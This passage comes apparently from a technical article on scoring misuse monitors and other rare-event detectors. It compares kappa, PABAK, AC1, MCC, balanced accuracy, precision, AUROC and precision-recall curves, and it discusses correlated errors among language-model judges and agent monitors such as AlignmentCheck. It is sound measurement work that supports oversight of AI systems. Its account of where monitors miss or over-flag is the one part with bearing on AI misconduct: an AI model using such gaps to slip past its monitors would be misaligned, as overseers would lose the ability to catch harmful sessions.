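| PABAK | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.964 |
| AC1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.29 | 0.28 | undefined | 0.38 | undefined |
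| Balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

PABAK, AC1 and accuracy fail the test in both settings. The other scores pass if an undefined value counts as a failure for the silent monitor. But kappa, F1 and the Matthews correlation are nearly the same for the monitor that misses 5 harmful sessions as for the one that misses 91. Balanced accuracy differs clearly between those two, but it is 0.97 for the running monitor even though 91% of that monitor's alerts are false.

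### PABAK

Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin introduced the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. They wanted to separate two influences on kappa. Their *prevalence index* (PI) is the number of joint positives minus the number of joint negatives, divided by the number of cases. Their *bias index* (BI) is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, again divided by the number of cases. For the running monitor, the prevalence index is (95 − 98,901)/100,000, or −0.988, and the bias index is only about 0.01 in size. Kappa follows exactly from these two indices and the observed agreement $p_o$:

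$$\kappa = \frac{(2p_o - 1) - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

Setting both indices to zero leaves 2$p_o$ − 1, which is PABAK. A detector's observed agreement is its accuracy, so PABAK is accuracy on a different scale. It therefore ranks detectors in the same order as accuracy, and a silent monitor gets a very high value whenever events are rare.

PABAK can differ greatly from the kappa a detector would have on a balanced sample, although its name suggests that it estimates that value. On a balanced sample, the running monitor's kappa would be 0.94, whereas its PABAK is 0.98, and the silent monitor's kappa would be 0, whereas its PABAK is 0.998. PABAK is the kappa of an imaginary table with the same total of correct decisions, divided equally between true alerts and correct silences, and the same total of errors, divided equally between misses and false alarms. For the silent monitor, the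 imaginary table contains 49,950 true alerts and only 50 misses. The adjustment keeps the total number of correct decisions fixed when it should keep the error rates within each class fixed. Byrt and colleagues recommended reporting the two indices next to kappa, and a prevalence index of −0.988 would at least show the reader that nearly all the agreement is about harmless cases.

### AC1

Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but defines chance agreement differently. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024) explain why in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*. Cohen's chance term assumes that raters guess on every case, which real raters don't do. If two experts label most cases negative, they may have correctly recognised that most cases are negative, but kappa treats much of that agreement as chance. Gwet's model divides cases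 into easy and hard. Raters always get the easy ones right and guess on the hard ones as if tossing a fair coin. If the share of hard cases is *r*, the raters agree by luck on *r*/2 of all cases.

Gwet estimates *r*, which can't be observed directly, from how evenly the raters use the two categories. His formula for chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two raters' positive rates. For the running monitor, *p* is the average of the base rate and the flag rate, or 0.00597, so chance agreement is 0.012, compared with 0.988 under Cohen's formula. Because AC1 subtracts so little for chance, it is very close to accuracy, and the silent monitor again scores higher.

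Westover and colleagues support Gwet's model but show that his estimate of chance agreement is biased when agreement is neither very high nor very low. Their maximum-likelihood estimate of chance agreement equals the observed rate of disagreement. The resulting score depends only on accuracy, so it does not help here. It rates the silent monitor higher (0.999) than the running one (0.990).

The more serious problem is that AC1's model does not fit a detector, though AC1 may well be a reasonable choice for two physicians who read the same scans. The model assumes that both sides guess at 50/50 odds on hard cases, but reference labels that count as the truth involve no guessing. If both sides did guess this way, the monitor's 1,004 errors would imply about 2,008 hard sessions, with about 502 in each of the four cells. The monitor would then have about as many misses as false alarms, and at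 least 500 true alerts. It actually has 5 misses, 999 false alarms and 95 true alerts.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another alternative, Bangdiwala's B-statistic. Its numerator is the square of the number of joint positives plus the square of the number of joint negatives. Its denominator is the product of the two raters' positive totals plus the product of their negative totals. It gives 0.990 for the running monitor and 0.999 for the silent one. They favour B and AC1 partly because both stay close to the observed agreement when the categories are unbalanced, but that same property makes accuracy useless for detectors of rare events. For the table in which the raters never agreed on a "no", B and AC1 are both about 0.89.

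### A screening model with a kappa of 0.045 and an AC1 of 0.84

The choice of score can make the same detector look weak or strong. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pick out studies for a literature review from their titles and abstracts. They ran it on 8,277 studies, 34 of which a human had marked as relevant. The model found 31 of the 34 but also selected about 1,123 irrelevant studies, so its sensitivity was 91% and its precision 2.7%. Kappa was 0.045, PABAK 0.728 and AC1 0.843. Yamoah and colleagues describe the AC1 as strong and note that kappa was low.

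A program that rejected every study would have had a PABAK of 0.992 and an AC1 of 0.996, so the model's AC1 of 0.843 can't be evidence that it works. The evidence is that it found 31 relevant studies and reduced the number of abstracts a person would have to read to find them from 8,277 to about 1,154. Yamoah and colleagues report these class-by-class results in full, and they argue sensibly that a false inclusion is less serious for a reviewer than a missed study.

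They see more support, however, for using the model as a second screener alongside a human, who would then reconcile any differences. A kappa close to zero is a good reason to be wary of that plan, because it would leave about 1,126 differences to reconcile on these data. In all but 3 of them, the model would have included a study that the human had excluded.

They also report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.60 across the human and three runs of the model. The three runs produced identical labels, so three of the six pairs of raters agreed perfectly. That agreement raises the kappa without adding evidence that the model agrees with the human.

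### The Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, where one column marks the events and the other marks the flags. Using the base rate π, the flag rate *q* and Youden's J, one can write it as

$$\text{MCC} = J\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

For the running monitor, that is 0.94 × 0.304, or 0.29. A silent monitor has a flag rate of zero, so the formula divides by zero, although some software reports 0.

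Delgado and Tibau prove that kappa is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision after both are corrected for chance, and that the Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of the same two numbers. The smaller number lowers a geometric mean less than a harmonic mean, so the Matthews correlation is higher than kappa whenever the two numbers differ and the detector does better than chance. Delgado and Tibau also prove that kappa and the Matthews correlation are equal when there are as many misses as false alarms.

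People often recommend the Matthews correlation for unbalanced data, but it still depends on the base rate, though less steeply than kappa does. Once events are much rarer than false alarms, making them another ten times rarer divides kappa by about ten and the Matthews correlation by about three. In the scenario by Baygin and colleagues where the base rate falls from one half to one in a thousand, kappa drops from 0.700 to 0.014 and the Matthews correlation from 0.704 to 0.074. Powers considers the Matthews correlation the right score for two raters of equal standing, which seems a more defensible use than ranking monitors. The running monitor and the cautious one get Matthews correlations of 0.29 and 0.28, even though an operator could easily tell them apart.

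### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is (0.95 + 0.99)/2 = 0.97 for the monitor in the running example. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it carries the same information as J. Opitz calls it macro recall in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* and shows that it is the accuracy a classifier would have if every class were equally common. Of the metrics he analyses in their standard form, only balanced accuracy and two close variants have all five properties he looks for, including independence from the base rate.

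That independence is useful when nobody knows how common each class will be. But the operator of a misuse monitor knows that harmful sessions are rare, and balanced accuracy weights them as if they made up half the traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 999 false alarms, because there are 999 harmless sessions for each harmful one. One miss lowers plain accuracy only as much as one false alarm. Most operators would presumably choose a ratio between 1 and 999. The monitor catches 95 more harmful sessions than a silent one and raises 999 false alarms, so it is worth having if preventing one miss justifies about 10.5 false alarms.

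Balanced accuracy therefore barely reflects large differences in the number of alerts. If the running monitor's specificity rose from 0.99 to 0.999, its false alarms would fall from 999 to about 100 and its precision would rise from 8.7% to 49%, but its balanced accuracy would rise only from 0.970 to 0.975. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions but raised 5,000 false alarms would also score 0.975, with a precision of 2%.

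### Agreement on positives and on negatives

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy in 1990 was to give up on a single number and report agreement separately for each category. In the notation used for detectors, with *a* true alerts, *b* misses, *c* false alarms and *d* correct silences,

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad\qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

The running monitor scores 0.16 on positives and 0.995 on negatives, while the silent monitor scores 0 and 0.9995. The two scores show that all of the silent monitor's agreement is on harmless sessions. According to Delgado and Tibau, Henrica de Vet and colleagues recommended the same pair of figures to clinicians in 2013, arguing that kappa is a relative measure and clinicians need an absolute one.

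For example, *Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project* (Schmid, Sexton and colleagues, 2026) compared what owners said about their dogs' health with the dogs' veterinary records. For chronic or recurrent lameness, the two sources agreed on 295 of 308 dogs, or 96%. But owners reported it in 7 dogs and the records showed it in 6 others, so no dog was identified as lame by both sources. Positive agreement is therefore 0, while negative agreement is 0.98. The same counts give a kappa of −0.02 and an AC1 of 0.96.

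Positive and negative agreement are still not quite enough to evaluate a detector. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe them as analogous to sensitivity and specificity, but the analogy is loose. Positive agreement is the same as F1, and the running monitor's value of 0.16 is far from its sensitivity of 0.95. The cautious monitor also gets 0.16, because the formula treats misses and false alarms the same way. Reporting sensitivity and precision separately distinguishes the two monitors, since the running monitor has 95% sensitivity and 8.7% precision, while the cautious monitor has 9% sensitivity and 90% precision.

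Opitz likewise advises researchers to consider reporting more than one number, including the recall for each class when there are only a few classes. He notes that researchers can use those recalls and the expected class frequencies to estimate precision on new data, but cannot recover recall from old precision figures. He also reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, to see how the organisers had chosen their metrics. Only about a quarter gave a formula for the metric, and nearly three quarters gave either no reason for choosing it or only a stock phrase, such as that it was standard.

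### Why "moderate" and "substantial" do not travel

Many papers describe a kappa value in words, usually with the scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They labelled values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

With fixed error rates, the label depends largely on the base rate. The example monitor's agreement with the reference is "almost perfect" when half or a tenth of the sessions are harmful, "substantial" when one in a hundred is, and "slight" when one in a thousand is. A threshold such as "kappa must exceed 0.60" would therefore pass or fail the same monitor depending on the share of harmful sessions its developers put in the test set.

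Labels such as "substantial" do not carry over from one statistic to another either. Schmid and colleagues treat agreement statistics above 0.60 as "substantial", including AC1. They therefore count owners and records as agreeing substantially on injuries, where AC1 was 0.65. Kappa for the same dogs was 0.47, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. On that scale, a silent monitor's AC1 of 0.999 would be "almost perfect".

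Yamoah and colleagues' screening model had a kappa of 0.875, in the top band, on a test of 56 abstracts, of which 17 were relevant. On the 8,277 studies, its kappa was 0.045, in the bottom band. Part of the drop came from worse performance, as specificity fell from 95% to 86% and sensitivity from 94% to 91%. But even with those lower rates, kappa would still have been about 0.73, or "substantial", if 30% of the larger set had been relevant, as in the small test. The rest of the drop, from 0.73 to 0.045, occurred because relevant studies were much rarer in the larger set.

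## How low must the false positive rate be before most alerts are true?

When events are rare, most of a detector's alerts are true only if its false positive rate is below roughly the base rate times its sensitivity. For the monitor in the running example, that limit is 0.095%. Its actual false positive rate is 1%, more than ten times the limit.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns sensitivity, the chance of a flag if a session is harmful, into precision, the chance of harm if the monitor has flagged the session. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, as before. Flagged harmful sessions make up a share πs of all sessions, and flagged harmless ones make up a share (1 − π)f, so

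$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the running example, πs is 0.00095 and (1 − π)f is 0.00999, so precision is 0.00095 / 0.01094, or 8.7%. This matches the figure from counting alerts.

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of harmful sessions with the number of harmless ones:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

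The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the rate at which the monitor flags harmful sessions divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Here it is 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. Before the monitor reads a session, the odds that the session is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 95, which gives 95 to 999, or 95 true alerts in every 1,094. A flag is strong evidence of harm, but harmful sessions are so rare that a flagged session is still probably harmless.

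When nearly all alerts are false and the error rates stay fixed, precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) notes that precision tends to zero as events become rarer unless the false positive rate is extremely small.

### Solving for the false positive rate

To find the false positive rate that gives a chosen precision P, rearrange the odds form:

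$$f = s \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The last fraction is 1 for a precision of 50% and one ninth for a precision of 90%, so reaching 90% requires a false positive rate one ninth as high. The table gives the highest permissible false positive rates for a sensitivity of 0.95.

| Base rate | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
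| 0.01% | 0.0095% | 0.0011% |
| 0.001% | 0.00095% | 0.00011% |

At a base rate of one in 100,000, a detector can raise only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless sessions if half its alerts are to be true.

Specificity is a poor way to express such rates, because values with very different consequences look alike. Raising the running monitor's specificity from 99% to 99.9% would raise its precision from 8.7% to 48.7%, and 99.99% would raise it to 90%. The tenfold differences are easier to see in the corresponding false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

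Raising sensitivity would barely improve precision. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions and still raised 999 false alarms, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so improving it could raise the likelihood ratio only from 95 to 100. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise the ratio to 950.

This lopsidedness also makes precision a bad target on its own. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) points out that precision reaches its maximum when the false positive rate goes to zero, even if the detection rate also goes to zero. The cautious monitor described earlier has a precision of 90% but misses 91 of the 100 harmful sessions.

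### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI systems. An intrusion detection system is a program that searches a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

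Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would affect 20 records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. Axelsson supposed that the officer would tolerate false alarms if they made up no more than about half of all alarms.

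With these assumptions, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision at the same false positive rate is 58%. He treated each group of ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, so this rate produces about one false alarm a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones. Precision would then be about 2%, and he expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

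Axelsson worried mainly that an officer who found most alarms false would learn to ignore them all, including the real ones. He was less concerned about the workload, since one officer could easily investigate a handful of alarms a day.

Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results, using the most favourable value wherever a source gave a range. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and some of those also failed to reach 70% detection. He estimated that these false positive rates would give a precision of between 15% and 0.15%. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour generally did worst. The best detector that matched known attack patterns came close to the requirement in a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, though he doubted that the simulated traffic was a hard enough test of its false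 alarm rate.

He concluded that one should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of harmless events. For the monitor, this means comparing its 999 false alarms with 95 true alerts rather than 99,900 harmless sessions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams maintain their detection rules, describes later research on coping with alerts as a response to his result.

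### Objections to a required rate

The inputs to this calculation are open to question, though nobody seems to dispute the arithmetic. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that even 50% was a generous estimate. Cárdenas and colleagues object that the likelihood of an attack and the costs of errors are uncertain and can change while a system is running, so an evaluation based on wrong estimates may be of little use. They add that an intruder will start by violating whatever assumptions the detector relies on. An attacker who adapts can reduce the detector's sensitivity below the value used in the formula.

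Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, reject any required false alarm level. They choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost, given the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. One example uses a detector modelled on an entrant in the 1998 evaluation, where 43 of 660,000 network sessions were intrusion attempts. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best setting catches 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.015%. By the formula above, its precision is only about 24%. Axelsson's officer would consider that a failure, but no other setting of this detector has a lower expected cost. This objection seems to rule out 50% precision as a universal requirement. It does not answer Axelsson's point about the officer, though, because the calculation assumes that people respond to alarms as they should, however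 many have been false.

The evidence is mixed on whether false positives are a problem for staff in security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's alerts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 of these staff. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Yet an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues had found that such staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners to find out why. The practitioners attributed most "false positives" to *benign triggers*, which are alarms that correctly match a rule, such as one for outdated software, but have a legitimate explanation in that organisation.

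*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, also measured the share of alerts that were true, using records from a supercomputing facility in Illinois. The facility's network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were connected with a successful attack. Another 27% or more came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, which correctly matched a rule but did not involve an attack. The tool's precision is therefore 0.01% if an event means a successful attack, at least 27% if failed attacks also count, and about 76% if every correct match with a rule counts. Anyone setting a precision target has to define an event first, because the choice can change the measured precision by a factor of up to several thousand.

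The centre's nine staff can't be reading every alert, and since 2020 a router has handled some of them automatically, for instance by blocking the address involved. The centre's experience supports Axelsson's arithmetic but doesn't show that people will patiently read alerts of which one in 10,000 is real. The 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target is a well-known illustration of his fear. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a newly installed tool detected the malware and one security team escalated the alarm, but the team that received it took no action.

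### Which rate, and per what?

Readers need to know how a published false alarm rate was calculated before comparing it with the required one. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found several conflicting definitions of "false alarm rate" in papers on intrusion detection. Some papers divide false alarms by all harmless cases, as Axelsson does, which would give 1% for the monitor in the running example. Others divide false alarms by all alarms (91%), divide misses by all events (5%), or average the false positive and false negative rates (3%). Erbacher also describes a paper that compares other papers' rates even though they come from different formulas.

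The unit matters just as much. Suppose that a monitor checks every message separately and flags a session as soon as it flags any message in it. A false positive rate of 0.1% per message looks ten times better than the running monitor's 1% per session. But if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless session of 50 messages is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

If all the sessions in the running example had 50 messages, this monitor would wrongly flag about 4,870 of them. Even if it also caught 95 of the 100 harmful sessions, its precision would be only 1.9%. To match the running example's false positive rate of 1% per session, it would need a rate of 0.02% per message. For half its alerts to be true, it could wrongly flag only about 0.0019% of harmless messages, or one in 53,000.

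Errors are rarely independent, and when false flags cluster, fewer harmless sessions are flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, a harmless session of 50 messages gets 0.05 false flags on average, so at most 5% of harmless sessions can contain one. The share is close to 5% only when flagged sessions rarely contain more than one false flag. If the flags come in groups of ten, because a few users discuss sensitive subjects at length, the share is only 0.5%. Developers can't work out the share for their monitor from the per-message rate alone, so they should count false alarms by session.

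Sensitivity also rises when the unit is a session rather than a message. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful messages will catch 94% of sessions that contain three of them, again if errors are independent. Base rates change too. OpenAI's estimates, for example, were higher for weekly users than for messages. All three inputs to the precision formula have to refer to the same unit, which should be the one a reviewer examines.

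Some monitors of AI agents combine many small decisions this way. AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set, given the user's request and the agent's actions so far. Its released rule flags the whole run if any step is suspicious. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per step and independent errors, it would wrongly flag 39% of harmless 500-step runs.

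Counting cases in an unsuitable unit can also make the problem look worse than it is. Erbacher estimates the staff needed to check false alarms on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, counting every packet as a case. A packet is a fragment of traffic smaller than a kilobyte, so the network receives about 120 million an hour. If 0.37% of them cause false alarms, there are about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst can check 12 an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. But analysts are unlikely to investigate packets from the same connection one by one, and Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is less severe when detectors work on whole sessions.

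One intrusion can likewise produce many true alerts. When an attacker took over a database server at the Illinois centre in 2021, the incident set off about 1,100 alerts, according to Yang and colleagues. Of these, 1,069 were for the server's attempts to log in to other machines. An analyst would count them all as one incident. Axelsson avoided the issue by fixing his unit at ten records, and said a more detailed study would use different units for different kinds of intrusion.

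### A second check on the flagged sessions

Few detectors can reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000 on their own, but an operator doesn't have to act on a single alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between responding to every alarm and ignoring them all. A more common solution is to run a second, more careful check on whatever the monitor flags. This check can be slow or expensive because it has to handle only 1,094 sessions instead of 100,000.

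Suppose the second check has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 1%, which makes it slightly worse than the monitor. Used alone on all the traffic, it would have a precision of 8.3%. But the monitor's flag has already raised the odds that an alert is true to 95 to 999. The second check's likelihood ratio of 90 raises them to 8,550 to 999, a precision of about 90%. On average, the second check confirms 85.5 of the 95 true alerts and 10 of the 999 false alarms.

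Each check misses some harmful sessions, so requiring both lowers overall sensitivity to 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, and 14.5 harmful sessions get through instead of 5. Most operators would probably accept the extra misses if alerts led to automatic bans. If people can review all 1,094 alerts, it may be better to use the second check only to decide which ones they read first.

Requiring both alarms is also not always the right rule. If the operator runs both checks on all sessions and responds to an alarm from *either*, sensitivity rises to 0.995, the false positive rate rises to 1.99%, and precision falls to 4.8%. Ulvila and Gaffney derive the formulas for both rules. They find that responding to either of two detectors gives a lower expected loss than requiring both, at the 1998 base rate and with a miss again counted as 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

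### When both checks make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two checks err independently within each class. For example, if the monitor wrongly flags a harmless session, the second check is no more likely than usual to flag it too. This assumption is convenient but often unrealistic. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, studies of combined medical tests commonly assume independence, partly because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other.

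Without independence, the probability that both checks flag a harmless session is no longer just the product of their false positive rates. One has to add a covariance term, which is positive when the checks tend to flag the same harmless sessions. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, gives the formulas:

$$s_{\text{both}} = s_1 s_2 + \text{cov}_{\text{events}} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{both}} = f_1 f_2 + \text{cov}_{\text{harmless}}$$

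For rare events, even a small covariance among harmless cases is a serious problem, because it is added to a tiny product, $f_1 f_2$, which is 0.0001 here. If the checks' flags on harmless sessions have a correlation of 0.05, the covariance is about 0.0005, five times as large as the product. The table applies the same correlation to harmful and harmless sessions.

| Correlation between the checks | Overall sensitivity | Remaining false alarms | Precision |
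|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 85.8% | 59 | 59% |
| 0.21 | 86.9% | 218 | 29% |
| 0.39 | 88.1% | 396 | 18% |

Dependence between the two checks barely affects sensitivity. They miss only 5% and 10% of events, so their combined sensitivity must lie between 85% and 90%. But the number of remaining false alarms could be anything from none to all 999.

Dependence can also be negative, so that one test tends to miss the cases the other catches. For example, a PCR test for the coronavirus and an antibody test can catch different people, because antibodies can take weeks to appear and the infection may have cleared by then. Requiring both tests to be positive would then miss more people than if the tests were independent.

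For two AI models, positive dependence is the more likely problem. The last two correlations in the table come from studies of language models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among highly accurate frontier models, even those from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. These correlations cover errors of every kind, on tasks where the judges erred far more than 1% of the time, so they are only a rough guide to how two misuse monitors would behave.

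Using a different model for the second check probably helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among models that share a developer or a base architecture. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed work for mistakes, and 52% of findings overlapped between two reviews by the same model, compared with 37% to 46% between different models. The difference is modest, and the overlap includes correct findings. Even a different kind of system may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two types of AI judge made many of the same errors, so passing cases from one to the other helped little.

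An operator can avoid guessing at the correlation by measuring the second check on sessions the monitor has already flagged. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when tests depend on each other, the second test has a different sensitivity and specificity among people who tested positive on the first. A 1% false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic is the wrong figure to use here, because the monitor filters out the easy cases and sends the second check harder ones, such as nurses and security researchers. In the running example, most confirmed alerts will be true as long as the second check wrongly confirms fewer than about 8.6% of the monitor's false alarms.

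## At which threshold should results be quoted, and what do AUROC and precision-recall curves show?

The running monitor's 1% false positive rate depends on its threshold, and raising the threshold would lower the rate but cause more misses. Results are most useful when quoted at the threshold the operator will use, or at a few low false positive rates if nobody knows the threshold yet. AUROC, a common summary, averages over all thresholds, and when events are rare, most of those would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

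### Moving the threshold

Suppose the monitor's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for harmless sessions and another for harmful ones, with the same spread. A sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 then imply that the two means are 3.97 standard deviations apart. We can use this distance to calculate how the monitor would perform at other thresholds on the same 100,000 sessions.

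| False positive rate | True alerts | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 900 false alarms but adds 14 misses, which is about 64 false alarms removed per extra miss. Lowering it again to 0.01% removes only about four per extra miss. For an operator who would accept 20 false alarms to prevent one miss, 0.1% is therefore the best of these four settings.

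### Two curves from the same tables

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a given dataset the two curves contain the same two-by-two tables, except at points where sensitivity is zero. They also proved that if one detector's curve is never below another's in one plot, the same is true in the other plot. Two detectors can therefore rank differently in the two plots only if their curves cross.

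The two curves still look very different when events are rare. All four rows of the table above lie in the leftmost twentieth of the ROC plot, but their precision ranges from 2% to 86% on the precision-recall plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated detectors on 1,000 events mixed with either 1,000 or 10,000 harmless cases. At one threshold, a detector caught 500 events in each set but raised 160 false alarms in the smaller set and 1,600 in the larger. Its point on the ROC plot was the same for both sets, but its precision fell from about 75% to 25%.

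The area under the precision-recall curve is called AUPRC or *average precision*. It can be calculated by setting the threshold at each event's score in turn and averaging the precision at those thresholds. A detector that scores at random has an average precision equal to the base rate, so a value of 0.05 is far below chance on a balanced test set but 50 times better than chance when one session in a thousand is harmful. Joining distant points on the curve with straight lines overstates the area. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 events and 56,164 harmless cases where the correct area is 0.031 but straight lines give 0.50.

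### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counted as half. Subtracting it from 1 gives the average share of harmless cases that score higher than an event. With an AUROC of 0.92, the average harmful session in the running example has about 8,000 of the 99,900 harmless sessions ranked above it.

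Neither calculation uses the ratio of events to harmless cases, so AUROC stays the same when the base rate changes, provided the score distribution within each class does too. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing results across datasets, but it doesn't show how much harder the reviewers' job becomes when events are rarer. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, fitted models that predict self-harm in the 90 days after a mental health visit. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.867 when 0.46% of visits were followed by self-harm, and 0.868 when 1.84% were. For the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk, precision was 12% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher.

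A detector can also have a high AUROC and a poorly chosen threshold. If the running monitor's scores are distributed as assumed above, its AUROC is 0.997, even though 91% of its alerts are false.

### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.92

Even at a fixed base rate, two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the thresholds that matter. Let harmless sessions have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both detectors. The *narrow* detector gives harmful sessions scores with the same spread and a mean of 2. The *wide* detector gives them scores with twice the spread and a mean of 3.16. For normal scores,

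$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful sessions' scores. The fraction is 2/√2 for the narrow detector and 3.16/√5 for the wide one. Both are 1.41, so both AUROCs are 0.92.

A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09. That is 1.09 standard deviations above the narrow detector's average score for harmful sessions, so the narrow detector catches only 14% of them. The same threshold is slightly below the wide detector's average score for harmful sessions, so the wide detector catches 51%.

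| False positive rate | Sensitivity, narrow detector | Sensitivity, wide detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 51% |
| 1% | 37% | 66% |
| 10% | 76% | 83% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of 20%. The narrow detector's small advantage above that rate, over four fifths of the plot, exactly offsets its large disadvantage below 20%. But a false positive rate of 20% would mean nearly 20,000 false alarms in the running example, so no reviewer would benefit from the narrow detector's advantage.

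Half of the harmful sessions have fewer than 80 harmless ones ranked above them by the wide detector, compared with about 2,270 by the narrow detector. The average number ranked above a harmful session is the same for both, because the wide detector ranks a minority of harmful sessions very low. At a base rate of 0.1%, average precision is about 0.06 for the narrow detector and 0.48 for the wide one, so average precision distinguishes them well in this case.

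### The dispute over average precision

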